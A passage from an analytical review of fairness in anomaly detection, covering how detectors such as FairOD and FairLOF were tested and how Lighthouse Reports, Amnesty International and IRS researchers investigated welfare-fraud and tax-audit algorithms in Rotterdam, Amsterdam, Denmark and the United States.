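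PatchCore's Dice score for strokes was the same on familiar and new scanners, but its false alarms on healthy brains increased. Its false positive rate was 0.03% in a collection that resembled the training data and 1.84% in one from older, weaker scanners. IterMask's rate rose from 1.7% to 16%. These collections also differ in who took part, so the scanner may not explain the whole rise. Whatever the cause, a clinic that kept the original threshold would get the extra false alarms, and if one group of patients mostly attended clinics with older scanners, that group would get most of them.

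Frotscher and colleagues also retrained the detectors on 92 healthy scans, 3% of the original number. They left out RIAD because its training was unstable, and PatchCore had used only 92 scans from the start. Lesion detection hardly changed except in UniAD, and false positives stayed stable except in UniAD and IterMask. They suggest this is because detectors cannot learn from healthy scans which departures from normal matter medically.

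This experiment changed the size of the training set but drew on the same sources, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the effect of training share in the X-ray experiments, which changed who was in the training set. It also measured false positives only on scans that resembled the training data. More scans of the same kinds of people add little, but this test can't show whether scans from groups or scanners missing from the training data would help.

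### Whether fairness survives the move

An organisation that has equalised error rates in the source domain may want to know whether they will stay equal elsewhere. Nearly all the research on this is about supervised classifiers.

An and colleagues use a weighted average to explain how a fair model can become unfair. Suppose a face classifier has no racial gap on bright photographs and a gap of 10 percentage points on dim ones. If 90% of the source photographs are bright, the overall gap is 1 point, and the model looks fair. If 90% of the target photographs are dim, the same model has a gap of 9 points. A developer can prevent this by making the model fair on bright and dim photographs separately, but only if the source data contain enough of both.

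They then moved real classifiers from one collection of face photographs, UTKFace, to another, FairFace. The classifiers had to tell men from women. The gap is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between two racial groups, averaged over men and women.

| Training | Accuracy, source | Accuracy, target | Gap, source | Gap, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 74.5% | 4.8 | 9.9 |
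| With a fairness penalty | 93.2% | 74.4% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| An and colleagues' method | 96.1% | 85.5% | 2.6 | 5.7 |

The fairness penalty halved the gap in the source domain but gave no benefit in the target domain. An and colleagues' own method did better. It also trains on target photographs without the correct answers, and pushes the model to give the same answer when a photograph is distorted, with equal weight on each group. Even so, the gap was more than twice as large in the target domain as in the source domain, and the method requires knowing the race of the people in the target photographs. In another test, a model trained on California census data to predict income fairly for men and women became less fair in other US states.

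Results for medical images are more mixed. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 classifiers on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were reliably more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less dependably. In eight of the 16 combinations of a finding and a protected attribute that the researchers checked, models that were fairer in Boston clearly tended to be fairer elsewhere too. The link was weak in three combinations and negative in five, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

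One of their examples goes the other way, from Stanford to Boston. The model decides whether an X-ray shows no disease, so a false positive here is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues use this to break the target gap into parts:

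gap in target = gap in source + change for women − change for men

A developer who works only on the source gap controls one of the three terms. Part of the change may come from the thresholds rather than the images, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset, and 10% of X-rays at Stanford had no finding, compared with 40% in Boston.

On average over 42 tests, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' race, sex or age gave fairer results elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest source gap. That fits An and colleagues' account, since a model that relies less on these attributes is affected less when their link with disease changes. But this is an average, and a hospital can't know in advance whether it will be an exception.

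Some tests of this kind are too easy. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates a new population by giving more weight to one group's existing records. This changes the group mix but not the features within each group, which are what changed in the worked example. Asiaee and Aryan's correction is similarly limited, because it assumes that only base rates have changed. It estimates the new rates from unlabelled data and resets each group's threshold to restore parity. In a real deployment, several things usually change at once. In Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare model, discussed later, the bias reversed direction.

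Very little comparable work exists for anomaly detectors, even from 2025 and 2026. The obvious experiment would be to fix a detector and its threshold, measure each group's false positive rate in the source domain, and measure it again in a new population. Frotscher and colleagues come close, but they measured the sex and age gaps in one study and the effect of new scanners in others. They also did not examine ethnicity. No study has tested whether an unfamiliar scanner widens the gap between men and women or between old and young.

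## Tests of detectors designed to treat groups equally

An agency that wanted equal flag rates could rank the members of each group separately and flag the top 5% of each list. P and Abraham call this quota simple and effective for one protected attribute with a few values. It becomes impractical with several attributes, because nationality and ethnicity alone can produce over 2,000 combinations, while an agency may have staff to check only a few hundred people. Shekhar and colleagues reject the quota even for one attribute, because it raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds. Several teams have therefore tried to build equality into the detector itself, and their tests examine whether this can remove the gap in flag rates and what is lost in doing so.

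### Correcting neighbourhood distances

P and Abraham's method, FairLOF, modifies local outlier factor. Suppose 75% of the people in a dataset are men, and people of the same sex tend to have similar records. A woman will then have many men among her nearest neighbours, and they will be further from her than a typical man's neighbours are from him. Her surroundings look sparse, so her score rises. FairLOF shortens her distances to compensate. With one protected attribute, the distance to her k-th neighbour becomes

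corrected distance = distance × (1 − λ × W × D × V)

V is the share of a person's k nearest neighbours who belong to another group, and D is the share of the dataset that belongs to the person's own group. W is a constant plus the amount by which the ordinary detector under-represents the largest group among its flags. The designer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set the strength of the correction. A similar correction applies to individual distances between people in different groups. If the ordinary detector flags the largest group too often, the sign reverses and the distances grow.

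The factor D has the odd effect of giving larger corrections to larger groups. With λ = 0.5 and W = 1.15, the distance for a woman with four men among her five nearest neighbours shrinks by 11.5%. The distance for a man with four women among his five shrinks by 34.5%, because his group is three times as large. P and Abraham added D because members of tiny groups nearly always have mixed neighbourhoods and would otherwise get very large corrections. But for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the same settings shorten the distance by only 0.6% at most.

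Padmanabhan and Abraham (2021) ran the fullest test in *FairLOF*, the published version of the same work. They used five datasets, including US census records, Taiwanese credit card clients and tweets, and flagged 5% of each, up to 500 cases. They raised λ until about 90% of the cases on either the old or the new list of flags were on both. For a list of 500, that replaces about 26 cases. The distance between the group mix of the flagged cases and that of the whole dataset fell by 35% on average.

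Allowing more replacements did not help. At an overlap of 0.8, the average improvement was 31%, and on two datasets the group mix was further from parity than at 0.9. Padmanabhan and Abraham attribute these reversals to noise, which is plausible because some of the results depend on few flags. In a survey of 913 university staff about Wikipedia, replacing three of 46 flags cut the distance from parity by 54%, but replacing five cut it by only 14%. The overlaps for the smallest dataset, of school pupils, are consistent with replacing one and then two names on a list of 20.

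Padmanabhan and Abraham had no labels for true anomalies, so they measured their detector's quality by its agreement with the ordinary detector. High agreement is only reassuring if the ordinary detector works well. Song, Li and Liu (2021) tested both detectors on seven datasets with stand-in labels in *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection*. Each detector had an average AUROC of 0.53, and both did worse than random scoring on three of the datasets.

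### Penalties in the training loss

FairOD, by Shekhar and colleagues, starts from an ordinary autoencoder and adds two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

L = α × L_base + (1 − α) × L_SP + γ × L_GF

L_base = total reconstruction error

L_SP = |correlation between anomaly score and group membership|

L_GF = Σ over groups of (1 − agreement with the original ranking)

The designer sets the weights α and γ. The term L_SP pushes towards statistical parity. A detector could satisfy it by flagging people at random, so L_GF penalises changes to the order in which the ordinary autoencoder ranked the members of each group. For each group, the agreement is

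agreement = (1/M) × Σ (2^s₀ − 1) / log₂(1 + r)

where s₀ is a person's score from the ordinary autoencoder, r is the person's new rank within the group, and M is the largest value the sum can take. Moving someone from first place to third halves that person's contribution, whereas moving someone from 100th to 102nd barely changes it. The penalty thus protects the top of the list, where the flags are. Training requires everyone's group membership, but scoring a new person does not.

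Neither penalty measures exactly what it is meant to. A correlation of zero means the groups have equal average scores, but detectors flag the highest scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but group B's are 1.5 times as spread out, a threshold that flags 5% of group A flags 14% of group B. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not guarantee independence, but found that it worked well in practice. The ranking penalty relies on the original order within each group being right, which is doubtful for a group with poor measurements.

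FairOD was tested on two simulated datasets and four real ones. Three of the real datasets had real groups: women in census records, card clients aged 25 or under, and tweets that a language model classed as African-American dialect. Each cell below lists the majority first and the minority second.

| Data | Flag rates, ordinary | Flag rates, FairOD | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
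| Census | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Credit cards | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Tweets | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.57 |

The ordinary autoencoder flagged tweets in the minority dialect 2.8 times as often as other tweets, and FairOD reduced the ratio to 1.1 with no loss of AUROC. FairOD made almost no difference on the credit data, where younger clients were still flagged 1.4 times as often as older ones, even though Shekhar and colleagues describe the method as approaching parity across datasets.

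The ranking penalty also mattered for parity. When the researchers removed it and kept only the correlation penalty, the flag rates for tweets were 3.3% and 11.7%, a wider gap than with no penalty. The comparison with rival methods deserves less weight, because three ways of preprocessing the data gave AUROCs identical to four decimal places on the census records, and all three matched the ordinary autoencoder exactly on the credit data. The preprocessing may have had little effect.

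Song and colleagues provide an outside check on FairOD and FairLOF, although they were promoting a method of their own. Using census records, they measured how much the racial mix of the people flagged differed from that of the whole dataset, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The value was 0.483 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.001 for FairOD. FairLOF only reduced it from 0.154 to 0.131. FairOD can evidently remove a large disparity, but it failed when Ding and colleagues simulated people disguising their group membership.

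### Hiding group membership from the detector

Zhang and Davidson (2021), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, took a different route, which they call Deep Fair SVDD. It adds a second network, the adversary, to a deep one-class network. The adversary looks at the point to which the first network has mapped a person and guesses the person's group. Training alternates between the two. The adversary learns to guess better, and the first network learns to minimise

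L_SVDD − λ × L_D

where L_SVDD is the average squared distance from the centre and L_D is the adversary's error. The first network therefore benefits from keeping normal people close to the centre and from making their groups hard to guess.

Zhang and Davidson's motivating example used celebrity photographs. They trained an ordinary one-class network on faces tagged "attractive", which counted as normal, and used it to find "plain" ones. The 32 most anomalous faces were mostly men, and the 32 most normal were mostly women. The researchers also saw many Black people among the anomalous faces and mostly white people among the normal ones, but they judged this by looking at the 64 pictures, because the collection has no race tags. They measured the gender difference but did not test whether their method reduced the racial one.

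The test photographs contained equal numbers of men and women in both the attractive and the plain set. The ordinary network flagged 1,146 men and 854 women. The network with the adversary flagged 1,020 men and 980 women, and its AUROC was slightly higher. On the COMPAS records, where an anomaly was a defendant rearrested within two years, the ordinary network flagged 336 African American defendants and 198 others. The network with the adversary flagged 271 and 263, and its AUROC was slightly lower.

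The two lists of flagged people differed more than these totals suggest. Replacing 126 men with 126 women would have produced the new totals for faces, but the lists, each of 2,000 flags, shared only 70% of their members, so about 600 people were replaced. Zhang and Davidson take the overlap as a sign that the method mostly preserves the original judgements, and they found a sample of the replacements reasonable. Still, whether a person on one of the lists was flagged depended to a fair degree on which version of the detector the organisation used.

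Zhang and Davidson also tried balancing the training data. For the faces, they cut the larger group from 16,000 photographs to 4,000, the size of the smaller group. Balancing usually improved parity a little, but it reduced parity on one collection of handwritten digits, where the "groups" were two sources of images. Only the balanced face dataset met the US employment regulator's rule of thumb that the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher.

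Song and colleagues' own method combines an adversary with clustering. It scores people by their distance from the nearest of ten cluster centres, so it can represent several kinds of normal. They ran it with and without the adversary on eight datasets. Adding the adversary changed AUROC by less than 0.03 on seven of them and raised it from 0.49 to 0.59 on the eighth. On four datasets, it reduced the gap in AUROC between groups by an average of 30%. But on the two sets of census records, the racial mix among the flagged people already matched the population without the adversary, so that match must come from the clustering.

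Wu and colleagues (2024) found that when groups differ greatly in size, earlier fair detectors still flagged too many normal members of the smaller group. To address this, their autoencoder rebalances the two groups' reconstruction errors so that the larger group cannot dominate training. Another term in the loss makes the two groups' internal representations more similar.

### Asking what would have happened in another group

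Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection*, compare individuals instead of group totals. A detector meets their standard if each person would get the same score had they belonged to the other group:

s(x) = s(x′)

Here x′ is the person's counterfactual record, in which the entry for sex or race is changed along with any other features that group membership affected. Suppose that, in a causal model, belonging to group B lowers income by 4,000 and each extra 1,000 of income raises a person's credit limit by 500. A member of B with an income of 30,000 and a limit of 12,000 then has a counterfactual record with an income of 34,000 and a limit of 14,000. Anything about the person that the model does not explain stays the same.

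Han and colleagues learn the causal model from the data and use it to generate a counterfactual record for every normal person in the training set. They then fine-tune an autoencoder against an adversary trained to distinguish real records from counterfactual ones. They report good detection and counterfactual fairness on simulated data, census records and COMPAS. Nobody can observe a real person's counterfactual record, so fairness results for real people depend on the accuracy of the causal model.

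The definition is also close to statistical parity. Causal models of this kind normally assume that the unexplained part of each person has the same distribution in both groups. If so, the counterfactual records of B's members have the same distribution as the real records of A's members. Giving each person the same score as their counterpart then makes the two groups' flag rates equal.

### Whether equal flag rates are the right goal

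The main objection to these detectors is that equal flag rates are wrong if base rates differ. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with 100 fraudsters in A and 20 in B, and an agency can check 120 people. A perfect detector flags exactly the 120 fraudsters. Statistical parity instead requires 60 flags in each group. Even with the same perfect ranking, the agency then misses 40 fraudsters in A and flags 40 innocent people in B, which may be the minority that parity was meant to protect.

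Parity gives nearly equal false positive rates when most flags are wrong, but the rates diverge as the detector improves. If the agency picked 60 people at random from each group, it would wrongly flag 6% of innocent people in both. With the perfect ranking, it wrongly flags none in A and 4% in B.

The designers reply that unlabelled data contain no base rates. Base rates have to come from elsewhere, usually from records of past investigations, which also reflect where investigators looked. Shekhar and colleagues also wanted to equalise true positive rates, and to make precision in each group match its base rate, so that audits of flagged people would not distort later training data. Both goals need labels. The researchers replaced the first with the ranking penalty and dropped the second after proving that any detector with parity and better-than-random precision must overstate the base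 rate in at least one group.

A critic could object that Zhang and Davidson's nearly equal numbers of flags in the COMPAS data do not reflect the higher recorded reoffending rate among Black defendants. A defender could answer that this rate is based on arrests rather than on what people actually did.

Designers may settle for parity because they don't know the base rates, but that is not evidence that the rates are equal, so parity is not a neutral choice. Parity makes sense if the rates are equal, or if sharing the burden of being checked matters more than catching a few extra cases. The second reason seems reasonable for police stops and welfare inspections, at least until someone has measured the base rates by checking a random sample. It is much weaker for diagnosis, since few people would want a cancer detector to flag 30-year-olds as often as 70-year-olds.

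### Whether fairness came cheaply

Shekhar and colleagues, Zhang and Davidson, and Song and colleagues all conclude that making detectors fairer reduced accuracy little or not at all. Song and colleagues' independent test of FairOD seems to support this, since FairOD and an ordinary autoencoder both had an average AUROC of 0.61 over eight datasets. But the difference between the two varied widely by dataset. FairOD's AUROC was lower than the autoencoder's on a body-weight dataset (0.514 versus 0.719) and higher on census records (0.605 versus 0.473). On the body-weight data, FairOD's AUROC also had a standard deviation of 0.167 over 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point, so an agency that trained it once could get a decent detector or a useless one.

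The tests also did not cover the case that worries critics most, in which groups have different base rates. Shekhar and colleagues resampled their real datasets so that 5% of each group were true cases, and half of the faces of each sex in Zhang and Davidson's test set were plain. When base rates are equal, a perfect detector satisfies parity automatically, so there is no reason why moving towards parity should make detection worse. It can even improve detection by removing false alarms caused by group membership, which is how Shekhar and colleagues explain their occasional gains.

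Many of the detectors had little accuracy to lose. For the tweets, Shekhar and colleagues report average precision, which summarises precision across the whole ranking. Random scoring gets about 0.05 when 5% of cases are labelled as anomalies, and FairOD reached 0.06. The labels are also a problem, because they often mark something few people would call an anomaly, such as an income above $50,000.

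In *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (2021), Liu, Ma and colleagues combined the scores of many detectors, including local outlier factor and isolation forest. They chose the weights to balance staying close to the original combined score against narrowing the gap between the groups' average scores. On all four datasets in the main paper, AUROC fell whenever the gap narrowed. In six of the study's eight datasets, however, they assigned people or records to the protected groups themselves, in a way that would create a bias.

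The clearest exception was a breast cancer dataset, where AUROC rose as the gap narrowed. The original combinations had scored 0.77 and 0.90, while averaging the detectors' scores would have given 0.98. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing a ranking can improve it when it was poor to begin with. This may also explain some of the cases in the other studies where fairness improved without a loss of accuracy. An agency with an accurate detector, and groups whose true base rates differ, should expect to lose more accuracy by imposing parity than these tests suggest.

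## Investigations of welfare and tax systems in use

Most of the welfare and tax systems that outsiders have examined closely are supervised suspicion models, which learn from the results of past investigations. Denmark also runs unsupervised detectors, which look for unusual patterns in people's records.

| System | Kind | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, checks on welfare recipients | Supervised | Resemblance to people who had broken the rules |
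| Amsterdam, screening of welfare applications | Supervised | Resemblance to applications that officials had found worth investigating |
| Denmark, "Really Single" | Unsupervised | Unusual records among people who claim as single |
| Denmark, "Unusual sickness absence" | Unsupervised | Unusual patterns of sick leave |
| Denmark, "Model Abroad" and "Fictitious employment" | Supervised | Ties to other countries; signs of a sham job |
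| United States, tax audits | Confidential mix of rules and scores | Returns likely to contain errors |
| United Kingdom, benefit advances | Supervised | Requests likely to be fraudulent |

The British government is also testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, but it is not clear whether the model is supervised or unsupervised. Most of the evidence concerns bias from past labels and proxies. Of the systems whose type is known, only the two unsupervised Danish ones could flag people simply because few others live as they do.

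### Rotterdam: changing one attribute at a time

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) lists some of the model's 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, whether the recipient played sports, and a caseworker's judgment of how well the recipient could persuade others.

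The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and ends in a number. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model adds up the numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The city treated the highest-scoring tenth of people as high risk and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some got a home visit, at which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes, while others only had to send documents.

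To test whether an attribute changed the score by itself, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one that recorded everyone as a man and one that recorded everyone as a woman. It ran both through the model, so that each person received two scores that differed only because of sex, and counted how many people in each copy crossed the high-risk threshold. The journalists repeated this for other attributes and also compared the real groups in the unaltered data.

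| Attribute | Comparing the real groups | Changing only this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women score 0.01 higher on average | Women score almost 0.02 higher and are 1.25 times as likely to be high risk |
| Parenthood | Parents over-represented 1.7 times among high scorers | Parents of one child over-represented 1.09 times |
| Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk if not passed | More than 1.5 times as likely |

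Parents were over-represented mostly because of things that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Parenthood itself accounted for little of the over-representation. Being a woman did raise the score, but other differences between the sexes hid part of this effect, so a simple comparison of men and women would have understated it.

Age had the largest effect on the score. Changing it alone moved the average from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The model learned this effect for young adults from only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative training set of the same size would have included about 880.

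About 20 inputs concerned language. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor instead of good made them 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. The city points out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy, and Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scorers. But people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits nationally, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination based on origin. The small effects of individual attributes also added up. When the journalists gave everyone the attributes of a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to flag them as when they gave everyone the attributes of a single Dutch man.

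These results show that the model scored otherwise identical records differently, but not that it made more mistakes about women, young people or people who spoke Dutch poorly, because Lighthouse Reports did not know who had broken the rules. If women had broken them 1.25 times as often as men, even a perfect model would have flagged women that much more often.

Rescoring can also miss part of an attribute's effect. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the language requirement would take a long time to find a job, and that judgement was another input. Changing only the language entry leaves that judgement unchanged, whereas the counterfactual records of Han and colleagues would change both. Some rescored records also describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a very young child.

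There are good reasons to doubt that the labels recorded real differences between groups. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The files came from a mix of random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as one covering all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose investigations prompted by tips find a breach 60% of the time and themed investigations 30%, for both sexes. If half of the women's files but only a fifth of the men's came from tips, and the rest from themed investigations, 45% of the women's files and 36% of the men's would record a breach. A model trained on these files would rate women as riskier, though the sexes differ only in how they came to be investigated.

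Rotterdam had a reasonable case for using a model. It argued that finding a change in someone's circumstances early spares them a large debt later. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, adds that staff always decided whether a benefit was lawful, and investigated everyone in the same way however the city had selected them. By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of recipients, the model would find one in about 32% of those selected. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called its performance "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but roughly two in three of the people selected would still have been investigated without having broken any rule.

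The register entry also says that the algorithm did not process age, nationality or health status. This appears to conflict with the model file, in which age was the most important input. The city built a new model every year, so the entry may describe another version. However, the city told Lighthouse Reports that the findings did demonstrate risks of bias by age, nationality and gender. It changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. It later abandoned a replacement because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would act as proxies for people's origin.

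### Amsterdam: an attempt to remove the bias beforehand

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tried from the start to avoid bias in its model. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, reject more of those it did investigate, and treat vulnerable groups better than its caseworkers had. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which staff can inspect feature by feature. It used 15 features, none of which stated an applicant's sex or origin. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

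Officials had labelled more than half of the past investigations in the training data "investigation worthy", whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement, so caseworkers could have applied it more readily to foreigners.

For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports gives the following rates. The base rates in the last row follow from the others.

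| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60% | 67% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

Lighthouse Reports received results for three data sets (the old investigation files, a trial on recent applications and a live pilot) and doesn't say which one produced these rates. The base rates suggest the old files, because that was the only set in which about half of all cases counted as investigation-worthy. This isn't certain, since the ratio between the two shares of wrongly flagged people, 1.3, matches what the city found in its trial. Either way, the table doesn't show that Amsterdam flagged half of its foreign applicants in real life.

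City officials chose to equalise the third row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. They reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that no group should bear more of this harm than another. Because true cases are common in the table, this share differs a lot from the false positive rate. The share wrongly flagged was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

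The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' own process had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

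To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much each old case counted. Cases labelled worth investigating counted for more if the applicant was Western and for less if not. The reverse applied to the other cases. Suppose officials had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 cases brings both groups to 50. Nationality then no longer predicts the label overall, so features that stand in for nationality lose much of their influence.

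On the earlier data, the city's adjustment made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants whom the model wrongly flagged almost equal. But the gap between full-time parents and others, which the city had not set out to change, grew.

In a pilot from June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. Its bias had reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were barely more likely than before to find anything. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

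Lighthouse Reports blames the extra flags on a threshold that was too low, which is plausible because a model trained on files in which half the cases warranted investigation will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. The reversal is harder to explain. The model's results had been almost equal across nationality groups on older data, so the cause probably lies partly in later changes. The applicants were different, and investigators may have judged cases differently once their findings had real consequences. Chance could also account for some of the reversal, since the pilot covered only three months of applications.

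Amsterdam deserves credit for checking the model for bias before relying on it, and for stopping when the pilot failed. But shelving the model did not remove bias from the process, because applications went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had fallen more heavily on women.

### Whether one disparity must grow when another shrinks

Lighthouse Reports concludes from the Amsterdam case that, where base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". This claim is stronger than the theorem behind it. Chouldechova's relation rules out making every measure equal across groups at once, apart from trivial cases, but it does not prevent several gaps from shrinking together.

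In a hypothetical example, an agency screens 1,000 people in each of two groups. It then obtains better records for group B, which let it drop half of the false alarms in that group.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 10.5% | 28% | 20% |
| Precision | 57% | 43% | 60% |

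The gap in false positive rates falls from 15 percentage points to 5, the gap in flag rates from 17.5 to 9.5, and the gap in precision from 14 to 3. The true positive rates stay equal. Some gap must remain because the base rates still differ, but none of the gaps had to grow.

Trade-offs are more common with reweighting and new thresholds than with better records, which add information. They also depend on where the model starts. Amsterdam's first model raised more false alarms among non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on them were more often correct. Flagging fewer of them would narrow the gaps in flag rates and false positive rates but would probably widen the gap in precision (the share of flags that are correct), which did grow after the reweighting. Britain's model for benefit advances has produced both more false alarms and less reliable flags for older claimants. Raising the threshold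 for a group in that position can narrow all three gaps.

### Denmark: looking for unusual households

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays many of Denmark's benefits, was using up to 60 algorithms for fraud control and other purposes in 2019. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes four of them, based on partly redacted documents and interviews with officials. All four are applied to people who already receive a benefit, and their results are added to a list of cases for staff to consider.

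UDK uses an isolation forest called "Really Single" to look for people with undeclared partners, because single parents and single pensioners get more money than couples. The known inputs include income, marital status, how long the person has lived in the area and in Denmark, and the home's size and number of rooms. A large home might point to a second adult, but the detector measures only how unusual the record is.

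Random cuts isolate a record fastest when it is far from the others. A claimant who shares a very large home with parents and children would therefore stand out, as would someone who moved to Denmark last year if nearly all other claimants have lived there for decades.

The theory and the simulations give good reason to expect higher anomaly scores for the people Amnesty International considers at risk. They include married people who live apart because of a disability, older couples who keep separate homes, and multigenerational households, which are common in migrant communities. UDK refused to release the data needed to test this prediction, so Amnesty International has no flag rates or error rates for any group. It also does not know how much weight each input carries.

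The "Unusual sickness absence" algorithm sorts people into dense clusters and picks out suspicious patterns of leave. People with rare or fluctuating illnesses seem the most likely to be flagged, but UDK blacked out so many of the inputs that one can say little more.

One of the two supervised models, "Fictitious employment", is meant to detect people who invent a job to claim maternity benefit. It was trained on roughly 30 known cases. If three of those 30 people shared some characteristic, the true share among everyone who commits this fraud could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the model is unlikely to weight that characteristic correctly.

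"Model Abroad" estimates how strong a person's ties to other countries are, because some people move away without telling UDK and keep receiving benefits. Citizenship is one of its inputs. According to the documents, UDK gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, though it does not use the result on its own to identify fraud. Amnesty International calls this direct discrimination. Its case is stronger here than for "Really Single", because one can object to the use of citizenship without knowing any error rates. Foreign ties are relevant to whether someone has moved abroad, but that does not explain why ties outside the area should count for more.

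UDK rejects the criticism. It says that a caseworker reviews every case before anything happens to the person, and that its controls are proportionate and comply with Danish and European law. Annika Jacobsen, who headed its data unit, asked Lighthouse Reports whether it was really a violation for someone to be "in the stomach of the machine". Copenhagen took up 13% of the cases that the unit flagged. This supports the claim that people filter the output, and it also means the city thought most of the flags were not worth pursuing. The 13% is not a measure of the system's precision, because nobody established whether the people in the other 87% of cases were innocent.

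### United States: how the aim of an audit changes who gets one

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used names and places of residence to estimate how likely each taxpayer was to be Black. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They calculated a range because the race estimates are often wrong for individuals.

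The gap in audit rates arose mainly among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants much more often than other claimants. Black taxpayers also claim the credit more often than others, but this contributed less to the gap.

Unlike the journalists in Rotterdam, Elzayn and colleagues could test whether higher error rates among Black claimants explained the disparity, because the IRS also audits some returns at random. They used these audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to examine. If the agency had selected the returns with the most unreported tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. The disparity appeared in simulations where the agency tried to avoid audits that find nothing, or looked only for wrongly claimed credits rather than all errors in a return. Limiting the number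 of complicated returns that the agency could audit had a similar effect.

An agency's aim affects which tax returns it audits, as two hypothetical returns show. The first has an 80% chance of an error worth $2,000, so an audit recovers $1,600 on average. The second has a 40% chance of an error worth $10,000, so an audit recovers $4,000 on average. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits picks the first, and one that wants to recover the most money picks the second. If Black taxpayers file more returns of the first kind, the choice between these aims creates a racial gap even when both predictions are perfect.

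Both aims that produced the gap are reasonable. An audit that finds nothing burdens an honest person, and wrongly paid credits are hard to get back. The IRS can also check simple returns cheaply by post, whereas returns with business income need trained examiners. But the agency chose these aims itself, and an efficient search for unpaid tax does not require them.

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers were audited more than their share of the population would suggest. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of the earned income tax credit and change how it selected returns. Reducing these audits lowers the number of Black taxpayers audited, but whether Black claimants are still more likely to be audited than other claimants depends on how the IRS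 changes its selection of returns.

### United Kingdom: what the published figures leave open

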